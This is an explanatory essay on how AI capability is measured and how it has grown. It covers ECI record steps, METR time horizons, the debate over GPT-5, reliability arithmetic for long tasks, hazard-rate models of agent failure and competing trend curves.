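Two models with close scores can also change places later. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken the record with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. In the July scores, a shift of about a point in the joint fit put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.29 to 161.00, so Fable 5 no longer counts as a record.

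By November 2026 the record had risen to 174 points, held by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Globaia, which publishes charts based on Epoch AI's data. That edition has GPT-4 at 122 instead of 125.8, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Both editions set GPT-5 at 150, which makes it a safer baseline, although a new fit can still stretch the scale above it. The record was 11 points above GPT-5 in April 2026 and 24 points above it in November.

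### The same steps as longer tasks

As a rule of thumb, the 80% time horizon doubles with every five ECI points. By that rule, a mean step of 1.6 points makes the tasks a model can complete about 25% longer, and all 22 steps together make them about 137 times as long (2^(35.5/5)). If each step had instead added the same amount, 25% of GPT-4's horizon, the tasks would be only 6.5 times as long.

The two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, again account for a large share of the growth. By the same rule, they together multiplied task length by 5.3, and the other 20 steps multiplied it by 26. Twenty-two steps of the median size, 15%, would have multiplied it by only 21. A forecaster who extrapolated from the median release would therefore have missed most of the growth. Extrapolating from the mean avoids this, but it assumes that occasional large steps will continue.

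METR's measurements are close to what the rule implies. According to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which is 27 times as long. Under the rule, the 24.2-point ECI difference between the two models implies a horizon 29 times as long. The rule predicts 80% horizons, but 50% and 80% horizons grow by the same factor if the slope of the model's success curve stays the same.

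The match is looser for a single release. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 ECI points more than Claude Opus 4.5, which implies a horizon 2.3 times as long. The ratio between METR's estimates for the two models is 2.5 with all its tasks, and about 1.5 if the newer model's estimate excludes the public tasks.

This agreement is not an independent test of the rule, which came from comparing ECI scores with METR's horizons for many of the same models. The rule should therefore fit those models even if it fails for new ones. Testing it on the newest models is difficult because, as Globaia notes, METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Starting from GPT-4's 5 minutes, the rule implies a 50% horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-5.5 Pro, and one or two more records of the larger kind would take the horizon past 16 hours.

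### How frequent releases make progress look smaller

A release looks smaller when it comes sooner after the previous one. If the frontier rose by a steady 15 ECI points a year and companies divided that rise evenly among their releases, more releases per year would mean a smaller gain from each.

| Record releases per year | Points per release | Increase in task length per release | Task length after a year |
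|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 700% | 8 times |
| 4 | 3.75 | 68% | 8 times |
| 12 | 1.25 | 19% | 8 times |
| 52 | 0.29 | 4% | 8 times |

If an improvement that everyone would notice in a single yearly release were spread over weekly releases, hardly anyone could tell two successive models apart, but the model at the end of the year would be just as good.

Something like this has happened since GPT-4, which led the index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after it. The table has 22 steps, mainly because it includes models that never led because a better one came out the same day. None of the 17 led for as long as 100 days, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

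The average record step was 2.4 points in 2024, 1.3 in 2025 and 1.1 in the first half of 2026. Part of the first drop reflects a real difference between the years, because the frontier rose by 17 points in 2024, when both of the large reasoning steps occurred, and by 12 in 2025. It rose by another 6.6 points in the first half of 2026, so the yearly rate held steady or rose slightly even though the steps got smaller. Over a longer period, Epoch AI estimates that the rate rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards.

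A competitor's timing can also change the size of a step. On 5 February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both beat the previous record. GPT-5.3 Codex adds only 0.3 points in the table because Opus 4.6 comes just before it. If Anthropic had waited a day, GPT-5.3 Codex would have added 1.1 points.

The gain per year and the gain over a model that people remember using are therefore both better measures of pace than the gain per release. The argument over GPT-5 centred on which of these comparisons to use.

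### The disappointment over GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. In the table, it scored 2.0 points above the previous record-holder, OpenAI's o3-pro, and 24.2 points above GPT-4. By the rule of thumb, it could complete tasks about 31% longer than o3-pro could and 29 times as long as GPT-4 could.

The name GPT-5 had raised expectations, since GPT-3 and GPT-4 had both been obvious leaps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised them further by saying that the model scared him and comparing it to having a PhD-level adviser on any topic. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had considered using the name for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, but that all of them fell short of what it wanted.

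In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport described the disappointment with GPT-5, which he found slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others. Within days of its release, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Gary Marcus, a commentator who had predicted such a result for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He told Newport that he didn't hear many companies say 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models, even though the newer ones scored higher on benchmarks.

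Many journalists drew a wider conclusion. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested a slowdown in AI, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Two days after the release, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong".

Some of the anger was about the launch rather than the model's ability. OpenAI shut down its older models without warning, and the launch had technical faults. GPT-5 also combined a fast model with a slower reasoning model, and software chose between them for each question. Users could not easily tell which one had answered, so some people who judged GPT-5 by a quick reply may never have seen an answer from the reasoning model.

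Wildeford agreed with the critics that GPT-5 was an incremental step and that expert users were unimpressed. GPT-5 scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on a test of software skill and failed to beat xAI's Grok 4 on two sets of visual puzzles. But he thought only people with unrealistic expectations should be disappointed, because the model was in line with earlier trends. He had predicted a 50% horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The result fell within his interval, but the top of that interval is about three times the bottom, so it would also have included a poor release or a very good one.

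Wildeford thought GPT-5 ruled out the possibility that reinforcement learning would drive extremely fast progress through 2025. Some people had expected this after OpenAI showed striking results from o3 in December 2024. If they had been right, he argued, GPT-5 should have been a leap. He left his median date for artificial general intelligence at 2033.

Wildeford also suggested that OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, which he saw as the closest thing to a change on the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4. The ECI scores support this view. OpenAI's o1 scored 17 points above GPT-4, and most of that gain came in two large steps within about three months. GPT-5 set the twelfth record after GPT-4, so people had already seen most of the improvement under other names.

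### Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4

The journalist Garrison Lovely objected in *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* that critics were judging GPT-4 and GPT-5 by different standards. They compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old, but GPT-4 had impressed people who were used to much older technology. GPT-5 could handle about 12 times as much text at once as GPT-4 and cost less than a tenth as much to use. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% and GPT-5 solved 65%.

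When Lovely asked the New Scientist reporter which benchmarks showed a smaller leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the reporter named two. On MMLU, the score rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. Lovely pointed out that both tests were close to saturation, so neither had room for a second leap of the same size. GPT-5 even made the larger improvement on HumanEval if we count errors, since GPT-4 removed 67% of GPT-3's errors and GPT-5 removed 80% of GPT-4's.

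Epoch AI used METR's 50% horizons to compare the generations, since most tests that GPT-3 could do at all were saturated by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. This looks like a modest slowdown, and Lovely accepted that it might be one.

But the two gains took different amounts of time. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and its 36-fold gain is 5.2 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and its 25-fold gain is 4.6 doublings, or one every 6.2 months. Given how uncertain the horizons are, that difference is too small to show that progress sped up, but it means the smaller second gain is not evidence of a slowdown.

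Epoch AI also compared the generations on ordinary benchmarks and found large gains both times. This is weaker evidence because it looked for tests that people often cited in each period, particularly those on which the older model had done poorly and so left plenty of room for improvement. Epoch AI called the approach naive and said a fairer comparison would need much more statistical work.

### What came after GPT-5

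Test scores have kept rising since Newport asked whether AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". Google's Gemini 3 Pro set a record in November 2025 with a gain of 3.0 points, the largest since o1. By April 2026, less than nine months after GPT-5 came out, GPT-5.5 Pro led it by 11.3 points. By the rule of thumb, a model with that lead can complete tasks almost five times as long.

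Some gains on single tests were much larger. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* describes results on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88% on the second version of the test. The frontier moved less than this, because Opus 4.5 was not the best model of its time. But Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by about 13 percentage points on these problems, even though it didn't set an ECI record in the July scores. A release can therefore be a large advance in one subject without moving the frontier on a broad index.

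The sceptics' other claims held up better. Newport expected incremental improvements in place of the earlier leaps, and through June 2026 no model after GPT-5 beat the previous record by even half as much as o1 had. A rise in mathematics scores is also compatible with his view that developers were refining models for particular kinds of task. Marcus's remark was about how useful companies found the models, which neither the ECI nor FrontierMath measures.

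Wildeford's claim that progress was on trend held up well at first. The frontier rose by about 10 ECI points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by about 13 a year from GPT-5 to the end of June 2026. But his argument against very fast progress may not apply after 2025. According to Globaia, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. These figures use Anthropic's own version of the index (the AECI). The finding covers one company, and outsiders cannot check much of the evidence.

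Lovely had predicted that no release was likely to shock people the way GPT-4 did until AI systems could automate AI research, because competitors were bringing out better models almost every month. The records through June 2026 were frequent and mostly small, which fits that prediction. Globaia describes the rise to 174 points in November as a jump and leaves open whether it was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

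## How small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks a model can finish

A half-percentage-point gain in accuracy barely changes a model's score on a benchmark of separate questions, but it can double the length of task the model completes when the task has hundreds of steps and one mistake can spoil the result. If improvements between releases work this way, they matter more than they appear to. The argument starts from a simple formula, and researchers have since measured how far real models depart from it.

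### The arithmetic of a chain

When steps are independent and any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *H* steps with probability *p*ᴴ. The length it completes half the time is the *H* for which *p*ᴴ = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% step accuracy, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. A stricter standard, such as success in 80% of attempts, uses 0.8 instead of 0.5.

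| Step accuracy | Errors per 1,000 steps | Steps finished 50% of the time | Steps finished 80% of the time | Steps finished 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When errors are rare, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the errors doubles the length. Each doubling takes half as many percentage points of reliability as the one before. Starting from 99%, the first doubling takes 0.5 points, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125. At lower reliability, a point adds much less, and going from 80% to 81% lengthens the task by only about a fifth of a step.

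Sinha and colleagues used the formula in reverse to find the step accuracy needed for the 50% length to keep doubling at regular intervals. If the length starts at one step, the accuracy needed after *t* doublings is 2^(−1/2ᵗ). The first five values are 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%, and the value after ten doublings is 99.93%. The accuracy curve is almost flat by then, although the length has grown 1,024-fold. Someone who tested only single steps would therefore report that progress was fading, even though the length of task the model could finish was still growing exponentially.

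This shows only that the two curves are compatible. Task length grows exponentially only if developers keep halving the error rate at a steady pace. If each halving took twice as long as the last, length would grow linearly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord described a scaling relationship in which halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computation. Under that relationship, task length would soon stop doubling unless developers found ways to remove errors with less computation.

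### An experiment on execution alone

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether models can carry out a long chain of steps when they already know what to do. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary provided the knowledge and the words provided the plan, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

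The first experiments used seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. That implies an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen from its near-perfect start. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns, though each family had too few sizes to establish a general rule.

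To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so a long record causes some errors by itself. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell, an effect they call self-conditioning. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, the length of the record had little effect for up to 100 turns, but wrong answers in it still lowered accuracy.

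Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in a single turn. To measure this, the researchers gave each model a list of words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not get past six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

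If the chain formula held exactly, those results would imply a step accuracy of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would then separate a model that handles 120 steps from one that handles over 2,000. The single-turn test is less strict than the formula, because a model can add up parts of a list separately and combine them. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent (a model that works through a task by itself, usually with tools) must choose among many possible actions.

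### How real errors differ from the formula

The formula assumes a constant error rate. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this with a 400-step ledger. For each record, the model had to increase a counter by one, add two numbers and report whether it had seen the record's code before. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, made no counter errors across 20 ledgers, or 8,000 steps. Its error rate in processing the current record stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step, although Serval could not rule out a modest rise. Its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The formula gives a 50% length of about 365 steps at an error rate of 0.19%, but only 63 at 1.1%.

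Much of that rise occurred because later steps were harder. When a code had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed it no more often late in the ledger than early. But only the later part of the ledger could contain codes last seen 150 or 300 records before, and the model missed many of those. It also reported new codes as repeats more often, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 after it. So a model can get less far through a task than its accuracy on isolated steps would suggest, even if nothing about the model deteriorates.

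The assumption of independent errors also fails, though this doesn't always shorten the tasks a model can finish. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns text into a fixed-length code. The model had to make 196 tool calls in order and carry four large numbers from each call to the next. With 99% accuracy per call, the formula gives a 14% chance of success. On the main provider's servers, 21 of the 34 completed runs (62%) were correct, which implies about 99.75% accuracy per call.

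That success rate leaves out 71 runs on the same provider that produced no answer because they looped, stopped early or were abandoned during development. Including them lowers the rate to 20% of 105 runs. The failures also had a pattern, whereas independent mistakes would have been scattered. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the procedure's 64 rounds, and none of the successful runs did.

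At the same average error rate, more runs are error-free when errors cluster. In 100 runs of 100 steps each, an average error rate of 1% makes 100 errors. About 37 runs are error-free if the errors are independent, but at least 90 are error-free if the errors come in groups of ten, each within a single run. A model whose errors cluster can therefore finish more long tasks than one would expect from its average step accuracy, as long as errors don't raise the average error rate by causing new ones.

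The assumption that mistakes are never corrected matters most. If a model with 99% step accuracy catches and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, it performs like one with 99.9% accuracy, and its 50% length grows tenfold. Outside checks can have a similar effect. Without them, a model with 99% step accuracy finishes a 690-step task about once in 1,000 attempts. If a reliable checker tests the work after every 69 steps and the model repeats any block that failed, each block takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about twice as much work as a single perfect run.

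In Serval's follow-up, the model corrected an error only with outside help. After he changed one of its earlier counter values by 10, the error persisted in all 20 runs. If he also added an exact reminder of the true value before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20. *LEAD* (2026) treats the failure to recover from errors as the bottleneck in long reasoning. Its method breaks a task into parts, has the model look a few steps ahead, and combines overlapping predictions so that it can catch errors before they spread to later steps.

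Such methods make it hard to credit the model alone when it finishes a longer task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that long runs increasingly depend more on the surrounding software, including how it recovers from errors, than on the model's own reliability, though researchers struggle to separate the two. The survey found no theory that predicts how performance falls as tasks get longer.

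Accuracy still falls as tasks get longer, even in the newest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must correctly cause the next. On 13-step sequences, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth of what it scored on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

### A half-life for AI agents

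The formula counts steps, but most real tasks don't divide into steps of equal size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a task takes a person instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each human minute of the task, given that it has not failed already. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay:

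success = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

Here *t* is the task's length and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The formula also gives the other horizons as fractions of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of its length, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/69 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693.

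Ord found that this curve fitted METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the curve's predicted 0.32, given the uncertainty. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

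Claude Opus 4.5 fitted a constant hazard much less well. On METR's old suite, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. A constant hazard would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes. The 50% figure is very uncertain, and one of the method's main developers at METR wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But even at 3.5 hours, the ratio would be only 0.13.

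One way to explain a low ratio is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which survival researchers use when risk changes with time:

success = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

λ sets the overall time scale. The shape κ is 1 when the hazard is constant, above 1 when it rises and below 1 when it falls. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. Better models had longer time scales, but their κ didn't improve in the same way. He took the difference between people and models as a sign that people who get through the start of a task rarely fail later, while models keep a higher risk of failure throughout.

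In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that Hamilton's analysis had overturned his own constant-hazard hypothesis, but he remained puzzled by Opus 4.5. The ratio of the model's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon was 0.09. In a Weibull curve this ratio is 0.322^(1/κ), so a ratio of 0.09 requires a κ of about 0.48. Yet Hamilton's fit put the model's κ close to that of other agents, which is typically 0.6 and gives a ratio of 0.15.

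### What tasks of unequal difficulty do to the ratio

Ord had raised another possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Even if each task has a constant hazard, some tasks may have a higher hazard than others, and averaging across tasks makes the hazard appear to fall.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 hours on the easy half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half. Within each group, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is 0.32. For the two groups together, the 50% horizon is about 118 minutes and the 80% horizon about 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths, which lowers the 80% horizon. At greater lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easy tasks, so the overall success rate declines slowly.

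Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's success curves can't distinguish these explanations when the ratio is below a quarter. A mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce exactly the same curve as tasks whose hazard falls or rises. So Opus 4.5's ratio isn't evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go on.

Zhao also examined repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding on both runs should be exactly half the ordinary 50% horizon. That length would be shorter if risk fell during a task, because two runs include the riskier early part twice, and longer if risk rose. For frontier models, Zhao's median estimates imply a length of about 76% of the ordinary horizon in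 METR's first dataset and 70% in the second.

These estimates point towards a rising hazard, but they depend on how METR obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer dataset that people had completed under timing, the results for all ten frontier models were compatible with a constant hazard. The hazard would also appear to rise if tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for models. Deciding between these readings would require testing the same task at several lengths.

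There is other evidence that human minutes are not equal units of difficulty for models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's success rate can also change its 80% horizon a lot.

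METR's way of measuring horizons lowers the ratio further, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten its curve. When METR left those failures out as a test, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, rising from about a tenth of the 50% horizon to more than a fifth. Successes on very long tasks also flatten the curve. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Opus 4.5's long 50% horizon came partly from successes on a few tasks of over eight hours, while its accuracy on tasks of two to four hours stayed low.

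Researchers still disagree about how to count difficult tasks. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) distinguished a model's success on a task of typical difficulty for its length from its success on a randomly chosen task of that length. For a model that seems to have been Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was about 110 minutes by the typical-task definition and about 5 minutes by the random-task definition. METR's own figure on the new suite was 42 minutes. Moss first argued that METR had estimated the more optimistic typical-task horizon, but withdrew the claim after METR staff replied that their method comes closer to the random-task definition. A statistician working with METR also used the random-task definition and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, possibly because he relied on tasks that people had actually been timed on.

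So in practice, "80% reliable on tasks of this length" can mean quite different things. A user who knows that a task is typical for its length can expect a much better result than one who picks a task at random.

### Longer runs or better judgement

Sceptics can accept that models finish longer tasks and still doubt that their judgement has improved. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised the number of steps models could complete in a turn from six or fewer to hundreds or thousands, but the researchers had supplied the plan. The models got better at keeping track of a sum by writing out more of their work. Part of the increase in task length may therefore be what Sunehag calls grind.

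METR's measure partly answers this. It rates tasks by how long they take people, so a model doesn't score higher just by running longer. The extra computation has to help it complete tasks that take people longer, and METR's tasks require a model to work out what to do as well as do it.

Some forms of extra computation help more than others. Sinha and colleagues found that models could complete much longer tasks when they reasoned in sequence, especially if developers had trained them to reason with reinforcement learning. Taking a majority vote among several separate attempts helped only a little. Larger models also lasted longer than smaller ones without any written reasoning, so some of the improvement must come from training.

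Pai and Xian show that a fixed model's performance can also change a great deal. When they removed the model's own earlier reasoning from its input, success collapsed, and putting the same words elsewhere in the record did not restore it. A company could report a much longer horizon after improving only the software around a model. To separate the causes, testers would have to give successive models the same software and the same computing budget. Without that comparison, a longer horizon is good evidence that the whole system can do more, but weak evidence that the model's judgement in particular has improved.

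### When the last fraction of a percent matters

Whether another "nine" of reliability is worth having depends on the length of the task.

| Step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes a useful difference on a ten-step task and a very large one on a hundred-step task. A thousand-step task goes from almost certain failure to succeeding about one time in three, and raising reliability again to 99.99% brings its success rate to 90%. Such gains matter most when an agent works unattended, when a mistake can't be undone, or when nobody would notice a wrong result.

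Nobody knows how close current models are to that standard on long tasks. If a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is about three and a half minutes. With a Weibull curve and a κ of 0.6, it is 12 seconds. Ord reports that the Weibull and METR's curve fit the data about equally well but give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. More testing could settle this only slowly. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

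People don't meet a 99% standard on long tasks either. Ord notes that the people in METR's original study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and somewhat more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as people. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The measure is very sensitive, though, because a slight improvement in the model moves the point where the human and model reliability curves cross a long way when their slopes are similar.

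A low success rate can be enough if someone can check the result cheaply and try again. Suppose an attempt costs $2, checking it takes ten minutes of an engineer's time at $60 an hour, and doing the task by hand takes four hours. Each attempt then costs $12 with checking, compared with $240 for the engineer to do the task, so the model saves money if it succeeds more than 5% of the time. If checking takes two hours, the model has to succeed about 51% of the time. A low success rate is therefore more likely to be enough for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify than for large software changes that a person must read line by line.

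With a constant hazard, a model has a 5% chance of completing a task about 4.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. If results are easy to check, the model can still be useful on such tasks, because users can run it repeatedly and keep a successful attempt. This becomes less practical as tasks get longer, and at ten times the horizon only about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

Retrying also helps only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of success after a failure. According to Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian, 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. A 50% success rate across many tasks can therefore include a large group that the model nearly always completes and another that it nearly always fails. More attempts add little in either group, and for the tasks it nearly always fails, the user needs a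 better model or a person.

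## Whether the trend is straight, accelerating or levelling off

How long users must wait for a better model depends on the shape of the trend. If the frontier keeps gaining 15 ECI points a year, it will gain 45 in the next three years. If the yearly gain itself doubles every two years, it will gain about 79. At five points per doubling of task length, the first path would make the tasks a model can complete about 500 times as long, and the second nearly 60,000 times. If progress levels off, both estimates are far too high. Researchers have fitted straight, accelerating and levelling-off trends to the same few years of releases.

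### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. The first two measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the horizon doubles steadily. The third combined results on individual questions from several mathematics tests, using a formula like the ECI's. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, the second version of the test of unusual machine-learning problems.

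| Curve | What happens to the yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | It never changes |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own straight line |
| Piecewise line | It changes once, if the data justify a break |
| Log-augmented line | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | It rises at a pace set by a fitted exponent |
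| Exponential | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a definite date |

The comparison tested acceleration against steady progress. None of these curves can level off, although the reasoning split and the piecewise line could have shown a slower rate.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create a false trend. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score available on each day, one as a staircase and the other with sloping lines between records. The sloping lines prevent frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

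To compare the curves on the ECI, the researchers fitted each one to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict scores for the following six months. They then added one more observation, refitted every curve and predicted again, repeating this until the data ran out. A curve that only fits past data does badly on this test. The researchers also left out single observations, or short stretches of data, to see whether one model's lucky score had determined the ranking of the curves.

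Progress accelerated on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three measures, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

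It is still unclear whether progress changed pace once and is now steady again, as a fit with two straight lines implies, or is still accelerating, as an exponential or hyperbolic curve implies. Both can fit the data up to early 2026 better than a single straight line and still give very different predictions for 2028.

The reasoning split also relies on hindsight. Nobody could have drawn a separate line for reasoning models in June 2024, because OpenAI released the first one that September. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that developers made within a few months. They began to let models compute for longer on each question, used more reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. We can't tell from the data which of these changes mattered most.

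WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a real change of pace might not be visible in it.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. If Lewis is right that benchmark designers also moved towards what the new models did well, part of the acceleration came from the change in tests. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that something changed in 2024 on tasks a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about tasks it can't.

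### Why the starting date changes the rate

The doubling times people quote for METR's 50% horizon differ mostly because they cover different periods. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave about seven months for the six years up to early 2025. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found shorter doubling times for recent models.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
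|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The average growth rate over a long period can differ from the recent rate. Suppose horizons doubled every eight months for four years and then every four months for two years. They would have doubled 12 times in 72 months, or once every six months on average, but someone predicting the next year would do better to use the recent rate of four months.

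A short period has the opposite weakness, because one bad measurement can change the result a lot. If horizons double every four months, they double three times in a year. If METR overestimates the last model's horizon by a factor of two, which is within its usual margin of error, they appear to double four times, and the estimated doubling time drops to three months. The same error at the end of the six-year example would lower the average only from 6 months to about 5.5.

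The measured trend also depends on the tasks used to test the models. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with METR's old tasks and 131 days with the new ones. The time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Although the models had not changed, the lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

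The starting date has a similar effect on the ECI. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the frontier gained about 11 points a year. The rate rises to 16 if measured from February 2024, and to 17 from June 2024, because that period begins just before the two big jumps to o1-preview and o1. It is 15 from September 2024, starting with o1-mini, and 14 from December, after both jumps. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 15 since April 2024. A fair estimate for the period since the reasoning models arrived is therefore 14 to 16 points a year. The 11-point rate is lower because it includes the year in which GPT-4 had no successor.

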